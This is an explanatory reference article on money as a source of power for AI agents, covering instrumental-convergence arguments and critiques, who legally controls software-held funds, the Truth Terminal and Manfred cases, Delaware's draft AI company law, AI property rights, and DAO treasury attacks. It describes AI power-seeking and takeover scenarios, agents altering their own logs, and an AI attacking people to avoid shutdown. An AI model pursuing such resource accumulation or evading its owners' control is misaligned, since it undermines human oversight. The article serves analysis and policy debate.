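# Money as a source of power for an AI system, and what limits its spending

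## What it means to turn money into power

An AI agent is a computer program that plans and carries out steps towards a given goal, now usually using a large language model for the planning. Some steps cost money, and an agent that can make payments can rent computers, hire people, order equipment or pay for advertising. Each purchase is a *conversion* of money into an ability to act, in the form of computing power, labour, equipment or influence. Converting a given sum may be harder for an AI system than for a person or a company, because banks, sellers and courts designed their procedures for people and companies.

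More than other resources, money lets its holder decide later what to use it for. Grain rots, and a factory can make only what its machines allow. Money does not spoil, though inflation can reduce its value. It can be divided into sums of almost any size, and most sellers accept it for whatever they sell. It can also be sent as data, so a program with no body can pay someone to do physical work, such as moving a generator across town.

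### Why almost any goal might call for money

The argument that an AI system would seek resources whatever its purpose comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that a harmless goal does not make a system harmless. In a lecture on that paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he named the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter, arguing that having more of them helps with almost any goal.

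In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagined a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot needs computers to run on, and it would benefit from chess books and human tutors, which cost money. Because it picks whichever actions lead to the most wins, it adopts getting money and computers as subgoals. Nothing in its goal counts against theft, so Omohundro imagines it robbing banks. He expects such a system to shift resources between uses until one more unit would do equal good in each, which is easy with something as divisible as money. He describes these as tendencies that operate unless something explicitly contradicts them.

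The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its usual form in 2012 and called it *instrumental convergence*. He argued that some means raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* counts money as one of these means. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists economic productivity among the abilities that would matter to an AI seeking control, and describes it as "making money to spend on taking over the world".

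Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that people would build such an agent mainly because it would be useful. Creating and selling a profitable product takes planning and an understanding of one's own situation, including the sources of real-world power within reach, so there are incentives to build systems that have both. An AI may therefore handle money with its owner's full approval. If an agent told to make money on the stock market loses it by misjudging a share, Carlsmith counts that as incompetence. He reserves "misaligned" for behaviour that comes from the agent's objectives themselves, which he compares to an employee stealing from the company.

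### From resources to hired help

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, gives a bold account of what AI systems could amass. It sets motive aside and asks what systems with roughly human abilities could do if they worked together against people. It starts with one system that can do any job a person can do remotely from a computer. If training that system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and running it takes 10¹⁴ a second, the same amount of computation used in training would run it for 10¹⁶ seconds. That is about 300 million years of work, or enough to run several hundred million copies for a year each. The copies could do paid work and use the money to buy or rent hardware for more copies.

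In Karnofsky's essay, AI systems win human allies mostly through deception, threats, valuable inventions and promises of better treatment later. Payment plays a smaller part and is discussed in a footnote, which says that human allies could handle purchases and contracts, or the AI systems could sign and pay directly if people were willing to deal with them. The view that money buys almost everything goes further and depends on hiring people. Hardware gives an AI more of what software can do, but a hired person can also do physical work, meet people face to face and sign documents that a court will recognise. If enough people will do enough things for pay, an AI with a large balance can buy almost anything it needs.

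Each step in that chain requires somebody's consent, though. A cloud company has to accept the customer. A person who signs for a building acquires rights over it and may keep it or go to the police. Karnofsky assumes a working account and a willing seller in his footnote, and in his loop he assumes that more hardware is available at a price the copies' earnings can cover, but any of these can be missing.

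### What the philosophers dispute

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to an earlier step in the argument. He notes that Bostrom's thesis combines two claims: that some things would help with a wide range of goals, and that a wide range of agents will pursue them. His example is money, which would serve many of his own goals. He still would not rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Omohundro's robot robs banks because it has exactly one goal, and so lacks the reasons to stop that an agent with several goals has.

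How much power an AI system would seek also matters. Like many people, Thorstad hopes to receive his salary every month, but far fewer people take great wealth at others' expense, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would pursue control on that scale, and he thinks the leading arguments don't show this.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to put the case on a mathematical footing. In Thorstad's presentation, they define the power an agent has in a state *s* as

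Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward the agent gets from *s* itself, V* is the most reward it can collect over time starting from *s*, γ is the weight it puts on later rewards, and E is an average over the goals it might have. Power in this sense is how well placed the agent is to achieve whatever goals it turns out to have. They prove that if the futures available from one state include a copy of the futures available from another, the first state has at least as much power as the second under most ways of reassigning the rewards. Money fits this result loosely, since someone with enough cash to buy a server can end up with the server or with something else. But the fit depends on sellers being willing to trade, because a buyer whom every seller refuses can't get the server.

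Thorstad answers that we can learn little about a trained agent from what holds under "most ways of reassigning the rewards". He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, for example. Swapping those two values on paper is easy, but it does not follow that he could easily have grown up with them swapped. He also points out that if a designer replaced the model's single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, the same reasoning would favour going to those states.

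A 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares treats resources more like a budget. Their agent moves resources among regions of the universe and drains a region whenever it expects the resources to do more for its goals elsewhere. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the agent in such models is wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to respond to the reasons against doing so. He also draws on the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who found that few tendencies follow from minimal assumptions about an agent's designers. The agent would tend to keep its options open, keep its present goals and leave less to chance, but not to acquire resources. An agent that prefers to keep its options open might therefore be slow to spend its money, but it wouldn't necessarily try to get more.

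Thorstad's evidence from real systems is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. One answer to a hypothetical question is little evidence of what an agent would do with money to spend and a deadline to meet.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) models an agent that moves through a tree of choices and chance events and always takes the branch with the highest expected utility. Tarsney doubts the usual arguments that capable agents must behave this way, but adopts it as the standard assumption. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, he draws them at random, in a way that favours no outcome in advance and rules out no set of preferences. In this model, power is useful for most goals under several definitions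 of power. But none of these definitions ranks every pair of options by how much power they give. For example, whether an agent gains more power from a million dollars or from free use of a particular laboratory may depend on what it wants to do. The agent's behaviour is easier to predict when it can gain absolute or near-absolute power, because an agent that can bring about nearly anything can do well by nearly any goal.

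Instrumental convergence predicts least about ordinary sums and most about a fortune that would put near-total control within reach. Whether any fortune would do that depends on what it can buy, so the dispute about motives depends partly on how far money can be converted into power. If an owner has told an agent to earn or spend money, nobody needs a theory of its motives to expect it to try.

### Between the balance and the purchase

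Suppose an agent is trying to acquire servers. It has *control* of money if it can move that money in practice. *Title* is legal ownership, which belongs to *legal persons*. These are humans, and entities such as companies, that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A program can therefore control an account whose title belongs to someone else, and the owner may close the account at any time.

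*Know-your-customer (KYC) rules* require banks and some other sellers to establish who a customer is before serving them. A *self-held wallet* holds cryptocurrency that anyone with the secret key can move without going through a bank or exchange. It may contain *stablecoins*, digital tokens that a company issues against reserves and tries to hold at a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Whatever the means of payment, the *counterparty*, the other party to the transaction, can refuse it.

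If the seller agrees to sell, a small order goes through at the going price, but a large one uses up the cheaper offers and pushes the price up, which economists call *price impact*. It sets in sooner where *market depth*, the amount on offer near the current price, is small. A higher bid does not by itself obtain a *rationed good*, which is allocated by a licence, a quota, a queue or the seller's own choice. *Friction* is anything that makes a conversion cost more, take longer, fail or expose the buyer.

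### A bookkeeping formula

One line of arithmetic can hold most of this. It is this reference's own device, and none of the works above uses it:

N = S × c × (1 − l) / p(N), with N no larger than R

N is the number of units the AI ends up with. S is the sum in the account or wallet, and c is the share of it that the AI can direct. Fees, freezes and the discounts needed to sell assets quickly take away a part l of that share. p(N) is the average price per unit in an order of N units, and R is the most units that a licence or ration allows. N appears on both sides of the formula because the price depends on the size of the order. Solving it means finding the order whose total bill, N × p(N), equals the money left after those losses.

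The numbers in this example are invented. An AI can direct 60 per cent of a $10 million sum, and a tenth of that share goes on fees and other losses. Servers list at $20,000 each, and the average price rises by 1 per cent of the list price for every ten ordered, so p(N) = 20,000 × (1 + N/1,000). A quota limits the order to 150 servers.

| What the count includes | Money available or spent | Servers |
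|---|---:|---:|
| The whole sum at list price | $10,000,000 | 500 |
| Only the share the AI can direct (c = 0.6) | $6,000,000 | 300 |
| Losses to fees, discounts and freezes (l = 0.1) | $5,400,000 | 270 |
| The rise in price that the order causes | $5,400,000 | 221 |
| The quota (R = 150) | $3,450,000 | 150 |

Doubling the sum to $20 million would raise the order from 221 servers to 388 without a quota, which is well short of double. With the quota, the order would stay at 150 servers, and money beyond roughly the first $6.4 million would buy no more.

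Control and losses reduce what a buyer gets by the same proportion whether the buyer is small or large, and if c is zero the other terms make no difference. Price impact and quotas barely affect someone who needs three servers. Anyone who believes that money buys almost everything is assuming that, for most goods that matter, c is close to 1, l is close to 0, the price stays nearly flat and R is far above what the buyer needs. A sceptic can accept that each obstacle is moderate and still expect the buyer to end up with little, because the obstacles' effects multiply. The formula leaves out delay and the risk of exposure, and N counts servers without measuring what anyone can achieve with them.

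Averages can also mislead, because a freeze may take a whole account and an owner who finds out may cut the agent off altogether. If c is 0.6 because the AI directs six dollars in every ten, it gets 221 servers in the example without a quota. If c is 0.6 because there is a 60 per cent chance that it directs all the money, it gets either 336 servers or none. A project that needs 250 servers could succeed only in the second case.

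## Who controls the money when software holds it

An AI system reported to "have" a million dollars could be in one of several different situations. An assessor can distinguish them by asking who can move the money, who legally owns it, and who can take it back. With an ordinary bank account, the customer can move the money and owns it, and usually only the bank or a court can interfere. When software holds the money, the answer to each question may be a different party.

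| Arrangement | Who can move the money | Who owns it in law | Who can take it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| A self-held wallet whose key an AI can use | Anyone with the key | A person or company, depending on who supplied the money and on what terms | Anyone else with the key |
| An account in a person's or company's name | The account holder, and the AI within set limits | The account holder | The account holder, the bank or a court |
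| A company that an AI manages | The AI, as manager | The company | The company's owners, or a court |

A self-held cryptocurrency wallet comes closest to giving software money of its own. The network checks only that a payment carries a valid signature made with the secret key, and a program can produce that signature as well as a person can. But the key has to be stored on a machine that somebody owns or rents. Unless special hardware hides the key from them, the people who run that machine can usually copy it and empty the wallet, so an AI that controls all of the money may suddenly lose it.

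In the second arrangement, which is the usual one, the customer owns the account that the software uses. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, offers an agent that trades and buys research for its customers. The Next Web's *Coinbase launches an AI agent that can trade crypto* describes how the agent can work through a customer's main account or a separate one, both owned by the customer. Banks have no category for accounts owned by software. Under a bank agreement published by Increase, a payments company, an account belongs either to natural persons or to a business entity. The third arrangement relies on business ownership, since a company can own an account while a program decides what to do with it.

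### Why the law looks for a person

US contract law covered automated buyers long before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a binding contract even if nobody knew its terms. E-SIGN, a federal statute from 2000, also upholds contracts made through electronic agents, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

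When an AI orders servers, the person or company using it legally owes the price, even if nobody read the order. But under the model law, a customer who types 100 instead of 10 into someone else's automated shop can sometimes undo the purchase. The program must have offered no chance to correct the mistake, and the customer must report it promptly and not have benefited from the goods.

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of agency law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so an "electronic agent" is not an agent in the legal sense. A legal agent has to be a person, who can owe duties and answer for breaking them. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about a refund. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal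 held the airline liable.

An AI system also cannot own property, because ownership consists of rights that the owner can enforce against other people in court, and a program cannot sue. The program is itself someone's property. If a thief empties an AI's wallet, any claim belongs to the person or company whose money it was. Control of the money may be enough for purchases that are used up at once, such as an hour of computing. But a lease or a share certificate is of little use to an AI without a legal person behind it who can enforce it.

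### Truth Terminal and the billion-dollar joke

Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on X, was the best-known early case of wealth credited to an AI. Andy Ayrey, a researcher and artist from New Zealand, set it up in 2024. That summer the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. In October an anonymous person launched a cryptocurrency, Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), based on a mock religion the chatbot had been posting about. Truth Terminal promoted the coin, fans sent coins to a wallet associated with the chatbot, and in November the total value of all GOAT passed $1 billion.

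Most of those coins belonged to strangers. Truth Terminal's own holdings were worth millions on paper, but Ayrey controlled the wallet and, by his own account, reviewed what the chatbot posted. He later described plans for a non-profit to look after the chatbot and its assets. The chatbot's posts helped persuade people to buy, but measuring its wealth by the value of GOAT, or even of the wallet, would count money that only Ayrey or other people could spend.

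### What Manfred did

On 1 May 2026 ClawBank, a project that builds financial tools for AI agents, claimed that one of its agents, Manfred, had formed a company without any direct instruction to do so. JBizNews reports that ClawBank's announcement cited the registration of Aineko LLC in Ohio. An LLC, or limited liability company, is a common form of US company whose owners are called members. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* quotes Justice Conder, who runs ClawBank, as saying that, "to the company's knowledge", no AI agent had done this before. It also quotes a post from Manfred's account, which claims an insured bank account and an Employer Identification Number (EIN), the number that the US tax authority issues to businesses.

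BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells blockchain services, is the most enthusiastic account, but it also contains the best reasons for doubt. It claims that no human signed the founding documents. But it also explains that an EIN application must name a "responsible party", who has to be a natural person with a taxpayer number, and that the bank needs identity documents for the people behind a business account. If so, the form either named a human or was inaccurate. The anonymous site Claw Times (2026) maintains that the company belongs to the agent itself, but also that the law allows such a filing only if a human co-signs it, which is hard to reconcile with BlockEden.xyz's claim that no human signed.

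None of these accounts names the registered owner of Aineko LLC or the person whose documents the bank accepted. The registration might not identify the owner either, because Ohio does not require an LLC's public filing to list its members. Until ClawBank or the bank publishes more, the only evidence that Manfred owns a company is its developer's statement.

Other providers' requirements suggest a likelier scenario, in which a human passes the identity checks and an AI agent then uses the account. Increase's bank terms (2026) require a company opening an account to identify anyone who owns at least 25 per cent of the company and one individual with significant managerial control. Meow, which sells business accounts that AI agents can operate, connects outside software only after a human has passed identity verification. *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* (2026), by the venture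 fund Archetype, describes how someone at the fund tried the service in April 2026. After one typed request, the agent worked through the application by itself until it reached the verification documents, which the human had to sign off. The agent then had full access to the account.

If Manfred's bank worked the same way, the agent did the paperwork and a person supplied the identity. Having an agent do the paperwork still removes most of the clerical effort of starting a company, so one willing person could front for many agents. But each of those companies would have a human who could close the account, so the AI would keep its money only as long as that person cooperated.

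### A company with nobody in it

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that American LLC law might already allow software to control a company that has no owner. An LLC's operating agreement, the private contract that sets its internal rules, can commit the company to act on a program's decisions. If the last member, or owner, then leaves, the company might continue as a legal person under the program's control. Under the model statute that many states follow, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member, but Bayern reads that rule as a default that the operating agreement can change.

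Daniel Gervais and John Nay brought the idea to a wider audience in *Science* in 2023. Nay has since founded Norm Ai, a company that encodes laws and regulations in AI systems. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, summarize the essay's claim that several states have no law that clearly stops an AI agent from running a company without a human in charge. Even without a clear prohibition, a judge may still decide that the law does not permit this.

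Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written on the regulation of AI, replied to Bayern in 2019 that courts should not read LLC statutes in this way, since legislatures wrote them for businesses that people own. Lynn LoPucki, a specialist in business law, accepted in 2018 that algorithms could run companies and found this alarming. He argued that such companies would be especially useful to criminals, and that states competing for incorporation fees would be slow to shut them out.

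Scherer and LoPucki disagree about what a court would do, but an AI with money to spend would face other obstacles first. A bank that asks for a responsible individual can turn away a company that has none before any court rules on whether the company legally exists.

### Delaware's proposed Artificial Intelligence Company

Officials in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, want to test a more limited form, in which a company has an AI manager and exactly one owner. On 23 July 2025, the governor signed a resolution ordering the design of a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial with some rules relaxed (BillSponsor, *Delaware House Joint Resolution 7*, 2025). The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) reported that one of its subcommittees was developing the plan with a group formed by the Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez. John Mark Zeberkiewicz,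 a corporate lawyer, was the main drafter of the bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026). The draft of 2 June 2026 has no number or sponsor.

Under the draft, an Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) owns its property, and an AI agent manages its business. The company's owner, called the member, can retrain the agent, and can dissolve the company at any time and keep what remains after paying its creditors. Applicants to the trial must swear that they can shut the agent down. An AIC that loses its only member dissolves, which rules out Bayern's ownerless company. One AIC may not own another.

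Under the June draft, only the member may start a lawsuit in the company's name, so an AI manager whose supplier took the money and sent nothing would have to ask the member to sue. Press accounts have made the agent sound more independent than this. WHYY News' *‘Not putting brakes on’* describes an agent that could own assets and file lawsuits. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write, more carefully, that the company could sue at the agent's direction, but the draft doesn't allow that either.

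The rules on capital limit how much the AI can spend. The member must put in enough cash at the start, and top it up later, to keep the company "adequately capitalized". The company must be able to pay its debts as they fall due and must have enough capital for its line of business. It must also satisfy two conditions, in which M is a minimum amount that the Secretary of State will set:

total assets > total liabilities + M

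cash and near-cash holdings ≥ M

The draft gives no figure for M. Suppose M is $1 million, and an AIC has $10 million in cash and no debts. The AI could spend $9 million on servers and meet both conditions, since the servers count as assets. Wages and advertising leave no asset behind, so it could spend only slightly less than $9 million on those. In the bookkeeping formula, c could be at most about 0.9, even if the owner never interfered.

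In return, the company's debts are its own, and the member does not have to pay them merely for being the member. The draft makes three exceptions. The member is liable for failing to capitalise the company, for using it to commit fraud or wilfully break the law, and for letting it do business outside its stated purpose if the member knew or should have known. Most summaries leave out the third. The duty to top up the capital may also weaken the member's protection, because creditors can enforce it. Read literally, the duty would require the member to cover a large enough debt by putting in money until the company's assets exceeded its liabilities again. A court would have to reconcile that with the clause making the debts the company's alone.

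The agent must document every action in a signed record, which the member can inspect. The state can also demand the records, and the member must keep them for at least two years after leaving the trial. Before dealing with anyone, the company must disclose its owner's identity and contact details, its registration number, the liability shield, and the date the trial is due to end. It must also tell them where to complain and that Delaware does not endorse it. Its name must include "Artificial Intelligence Company" or an abbreviation of it.

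An AIC may pursue any lawful purpose except banking. The draft also allows trials only with a "counterparty", a restriction that has had less attention. A counterparty must be an entity, and individuals do not count as entities. Read literally, this means an AIC could pay a staffing firm but could not contract with a freelancer. That may be a mistake, since the draft's references to consumer protection suggest that AICs were meant to deal with ordinary customers. If the restriction stays, it will matter a good deal to an AI that needs people to do physical work.

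Each trial must finish within 24 months, the programme lasts 30 months, and the act expires 36 months after it becomes law unless the legislature extends it. A committee that includes the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice would choose the participants and could excuse them from particular state rules if the responsible agency agreed. The state could suspend a participant and order its company dissolved, and the committee's decision would be final.

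### The objections to Delaware's plan

Christopher Bruner, a law professor at the University of Georgia, told WHYY News that the plan had no overarching regulatory scheme for the damage AI-run companies might do. He hoped officials would keep hazardous businesses out, but thought the proposal gave little basis for knowing whether they would. David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania called it "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". Patibanda-Sanchez answers that the state is trying to define who is liable, and she and Nay argue that the activity will otherwise move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. Lawrence Cunningham of the University of Delaware thinks it would be irresponsible for Delaware, the leading state for company formation, to ignore it. Spotlight Delaware reports that company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year,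 about a third of the state's revenue, and that Patibanda-Sanchez presented fees from the new companies as a benefit.

Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), an article from a Canadian law firm, objects that fines and damages are only part of what keeps companies in line. Managers also fear losing their jobs, reputations or liberty, and an AI manager has none of these to lose. The draft tries to fill part of the gap by presuming that the agent knew whatever it could work out from its training and intended the foreseeable results of its acts. That helps a creditor prove a case against the company but does little to deter the agent.

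The activity log is also unreliable evidence of compliance if the agent can influence it. Fasken's article raises this problem, citing recent incidents in which AI agents altered records. It also describes limits coded into each agent and an automatic check before every action, neither of which the June draft requires.

Representative James Comer, the Republican chair of the House oversight committee, has asked Delaware for its documents on the plan. WHYY News' *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency* reports his concern that the plan could shield powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts. He also fears that hidden interests could use the rules to lock out competitors, and he objects to the secrecy around the state's partnership with Norm Ai. His request covers material going back to January 2025, including "internal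 AI chat logs", and set a deadline of 9 November 2026. The bill must pass before any AIC can exist, and as of 30 November, according to Fasken, it was waiting for the legislature to return in January 2027.

### Whether an AI should be able to own property

Other states have moved the opposite way. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence, along with animals and features of the landscape. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025, House Bill 469, would declare AI systems non-sentient and stop them from owning property, holding financial accounts or serving as company directors and managers. A ban on personhood alone might not affect Delaware's model, in which the company is the legal person and the AI works for it, but Ohio's bill also targets the AI's role as manager.

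The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think such bans would make people less safe. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they ask how humans and a very capable AI with its own goals would treat each other under today's law. The AI owns nothing, and people may shut it down or retrain it whenever they like, so it has little to lose by attacking them. People can see this, which gives them a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked.

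Their remedy is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage done to them. Each side could then gain from a long series of small trades, which an attack would end. Suppose trade brings the AI gains worth $1 million this year, and it values each later year's gains at 90 per cent of the year before. The whole series is then worth $10 million to it, so an attack expected to yield less would leave it worse off. The scheme depends on property rights because an AI would have no reason to earn money that somebody else could take away.

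Neither figure would stay fixed. An AI that can keep its earnings grows richer, which may make an attack more likely to succeed. Trade with people may meanwhile become less valuable to it as machines take over more of the work. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that even a party who is better at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. This shows that the AI would gain something from trade, but not that it would gain more than by taking everything. The rights would also depend on courts still being able to enforce their judgments against the AI.

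How worrying this is depends partly on whether an AI would want power on that scale, which Thorstad doubts. At present someone can nearly always close the account, replace the manager or move the coins, but an AI with property rights could lose its money only in the ways people do, through a bad bargain, a theft or a court order.

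## What decentralized autonomous organizations show about treasuries run by code

A *decentralized autonomous organization* (DAO) is a group that keeps its shared money on a blockchain, where code pays it out, usually after a vote. Many DAO treasuries have no bank and no single person who holds the key, so they are the closest existing model for money that software could keep. People have run DAOs since 2016, and a few have held more than a billion dollars on paper. Their record is fairly good evidence of what code can hold and pay out, but weaker evidence about an AI that decides alone, because people vote in nearly all DAOs.

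### From deposit to payment

The code is a *smart contract*, a program stored on a blockchain that the network's computers run exactly as written, including any mistakes. Contributors deposit cryptocurrency at the contract's address. In many DAOs, they receive *governance tokens* in return, which give them votes and can usually be resold. Money then leaves the treasury only when the contract's conditions are met.

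Cardano, a blockchain whose users vote on a common treasury, sets several conditions on spending. According to *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026), anyone who wants money must file a proposal that names an amount and a receiving address and links to a budget and plan. The proposer must also lock up 100,000 ADA, Cardano's currency, which was worth about $16,000 in July 2026. Representatives of the ADA holders then vote, and at least 67 per cent must approve. A committee also checks the proposal against Cardano's constitution and can block it even after the representatives have passed it.

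Many DAOs add a delay called a *timelock*. Keyrock, a crypto trading firm, explains in a 2026 report on DAO treasuries that the contract queues an approved payment for a set period, so that members who object have time to react. When the period ends, the contract sends the money without needing a bank's approval.

A treasury's contract can count votes and compare addresses, but it can't check whether the recipient has done the work. On Cardano, people judge whether a budget is reasonable and a team trustworthy. People also hold more of the power than "autonomous" suggests. According to Keyrock, some treasuries pay out directly after a token vote, while others rely on a foundation that carries out decisions or a committee with a mandate to spend. In practice, founders still control some younger projects.

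Voting power also tends to be concentrated. Chainalysis, a firm that analyses blockchain data, reported in 2022 that less than 1 per cent of token holders had 90 per cent of the voting power across ten large DAOs. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) found that one DAO had allowed tokens in its own treasury to be registered for voting. Five others had allowed the same for tokens that their recipients had not yet earned.

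### The DAO and the theft that Ethereum reversed

In the spring of 2016, thousands of people sent ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, to a contract called The DAO, expecting to vote on which projects it would invest in. In *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again*, Sirer (2026) recalls that he and two colleagues publicly warned people against it three weeks before it was attacked. Sirer, then a computer scientist at Cornell University, worried first that members who wanted their money back had to split off a "child DAO" and go through several waiting periods and votes.

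On 17 June an attacker exploited a bug and drained ether worth roughly $60 million. No authority could simply return it, as Fortune (2016) pointed out. But the waiting periods also delayed the attacker, because the stolen ether sat in a child DAO that it could not leave for 27 days. The Ethereum Foundation's *Critical update re DAO vulnerability* (2016) proposed using that time to change the network's software so that the ether could not leave at all. Developers abandoned this plan after finding that it would expose the network to attack, and prepared a more drastic one, a *hard fork*, which would rewrite the record of who held the ether. In *To fork or not to fork*, a post on the foundation's blog, Wilcke (2016) wrote that neither the foundation nor any other single body could decide whether to fork.

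The fork took effect on 20 July. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reported that it had moved about 12 million ether into a recovery contract, from which The DAO's members could reclaim their money. This was far more than the thief had taken, since it included ether that friendly hackers had moved to safety. About 85 per cent of miners, who ran the computers that added new transactions, followed the changed chain. A minority kept the old one going as Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed. Sirer puts Ethereum Classic's value today at far less than 1 per cent of Ethereum's.

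The people who run a blockchain can therefore overrule its code, though those who run Ethereum had unusual reasons to do so. By Sirer's account, the attacker controlled about 5 per cent of all ether, and the 27-day lock gave everyone else time to organise. When a bug in 2017 froze about 514,000 ether in wallets made by the company Parity, the owners asked for a similar rescue and didn't get one. A network would probably leave an AI with a modest balance alone, but an AI that held several per cent of a currency and frightened the other holders might lose its holdings.

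### Beanstalk and the price of a majority

Beanstalk was a stablecoin project whose depositors could vote to change its code. Under an emergency rule, a two-thirds majority could carry out a proposal immediately if it had been filed at least 24 hours earlier. On 17 April 2022 an attacker borrowed about $1 billion through a *flash loan*, which must be repaid within the same transaction. The loan gave the attacker 80 per cent of the votes, according to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025). The attacker used those votes to approve a proposal that emptied the treasury, then repaid the loan.

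Beanstalk's 24-hour wait did not help because it came before the vote. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that the developers had seen the proposal, which posed as a donation to Ukraine, and thought it very strange. They did not realise an attack was under way. A delay between the vote and the payment would have let them see the result before the money left. The contract also gave borrowed votes the same weight as votes held for a year.

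Compound, a lending project, did have time to respond when a group of large holders tried repeatedly in 2024 to move some of the treasury's COMP tokens into the group's own product, goldCOMP. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) cites three of the proposals. The last, for tokens worth about $24 million, passed narrowly in July. The group agreed to cancel it before any money moved, after other members promised to work on a way to pay income to COMP holders.

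*SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, explains that such a takeover is more tempting when the treasury is worth a lot compared with the tokens used to vote, because a simple majority of those tokens can pass anything in most DAOs. For example, if a treasury holds $30 million in ether and the holders who usually vote have $20 million of tokens, a buyer could outvote them with slightly more than $20 million of tokens. The purchases would push up the token's price, and holders who don't usually vote might do so, so the buyer would have to spend more than that. Sometimes a majority empties the treasury without wronging anyone, as when DigixDAO's members voted to dissolve it and share out its ether, which was worth more than all their tokens together.

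### How much the treasuries hold

Reports of the Beanstalk theft, including Fortune (2022), usually give the loss as about $182 million. Blockworks estimates that the attacker got about $75 million. Much of the rest was in Beanstalk's own stablecoin, which lost 90 per cent of its value as soon as the news broke. Most DAO treasuries have a similar gap between their value on paper and the money they could actually spend.

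Keyrock counted about $5.6 billion in a sample of 25 large DAO treasuries in February 2026, using data from the tracking site DefiLlama. About 80 per cent of it was in the DAOs' own tokens, although the summary of Keyrock's report says 86 per cent. Only 4.1 per cent, or $230 million, was in stablecoins, which come closest to cash for paying a supplier. DeepDAO, a site that tracks thousands of DAOs, has shown totals above $20 billion in recent years, again counting the DAOs' own tokens at the market price.

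Individual treasuries differ widely in size. *Mantle (MNT) Secures Top Spot in DeFi Treasuries at $4B+* (Coinspeaker, 2025) puts the treasury of Mantle, a blockchain project, at more than $4 billion. *DAO Total Net Worth Update* (SSV Network, 2026) gives the figure for SSV Network, which makes software for Ethereum.

| Treasury | Date | Value on paper | In its own token | In stablecoins |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
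| Keyrock's 25 treasuries | February 2026 | $5.6 billion | 80% | 4% |
| Uniswap, a token exchange | February 2026 | $1.05 billion | 99.9% | almost none |
| Aave, a lending project | February 2026 | $125 million | 41% | 33% |
| Mantle | August 2025 | $4.03 billion | 94% | 0.4% |
| SSV Network | May 2026 | $9.9 million | 72% | 22% |

Uniswap's treasury looks more than eight times as large as Aave's, but Aave has about $41 million in stablecoins and Uniswap has next to none. Keyrock compares Uniswap's holding of its own token to shares that a company is authorised to sell but has not sold. Selling a lot of a thinly traded token drives its price down, and the voters who would have to approve the sale have little reason to do so because they own the same token. An AI that raised money by issuing a coin would face the same problem, as Truth Terminal's admirers would have if they had all tried to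 sell their GOAT at once.

### ConstitutionDAO at Sotheby's

In November 2021, about 17,000 people pooled ether through ConstitutionDAO to bid on something that was not on a blockchain, a first printing of the US Constitution, at a Sotheby's auction. Smithsonian Magazine reported that they raised more than $47 million in a week, while other accounts range from $46 million to $49 million.

The group needed several ordinary institutions to bid. Blockworks' *Citadel CEO outbids The ConstitutionDAO in US Constitution Auction* describes a wallet with 13 keyholders, nine of whom had to sign any payment. Two members owned a Delaware LLC that would have held title to the document. A charity, Endaoment, passed Sotheby's identity checks and made the formal bid. Contributors were to receive a token that let them vote on what to do next but gave them no ownership of the document or the company, because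 selling shares would almost certainly have broken securities law. According to Every's *Notes on ConstitutionDAO*, which relies on posts in the group's chat, Sotheby's wanted the ether converted to dollars by 6 a.m. on the day of the sale. The thousands of people watching the auction live could not add to the bid.

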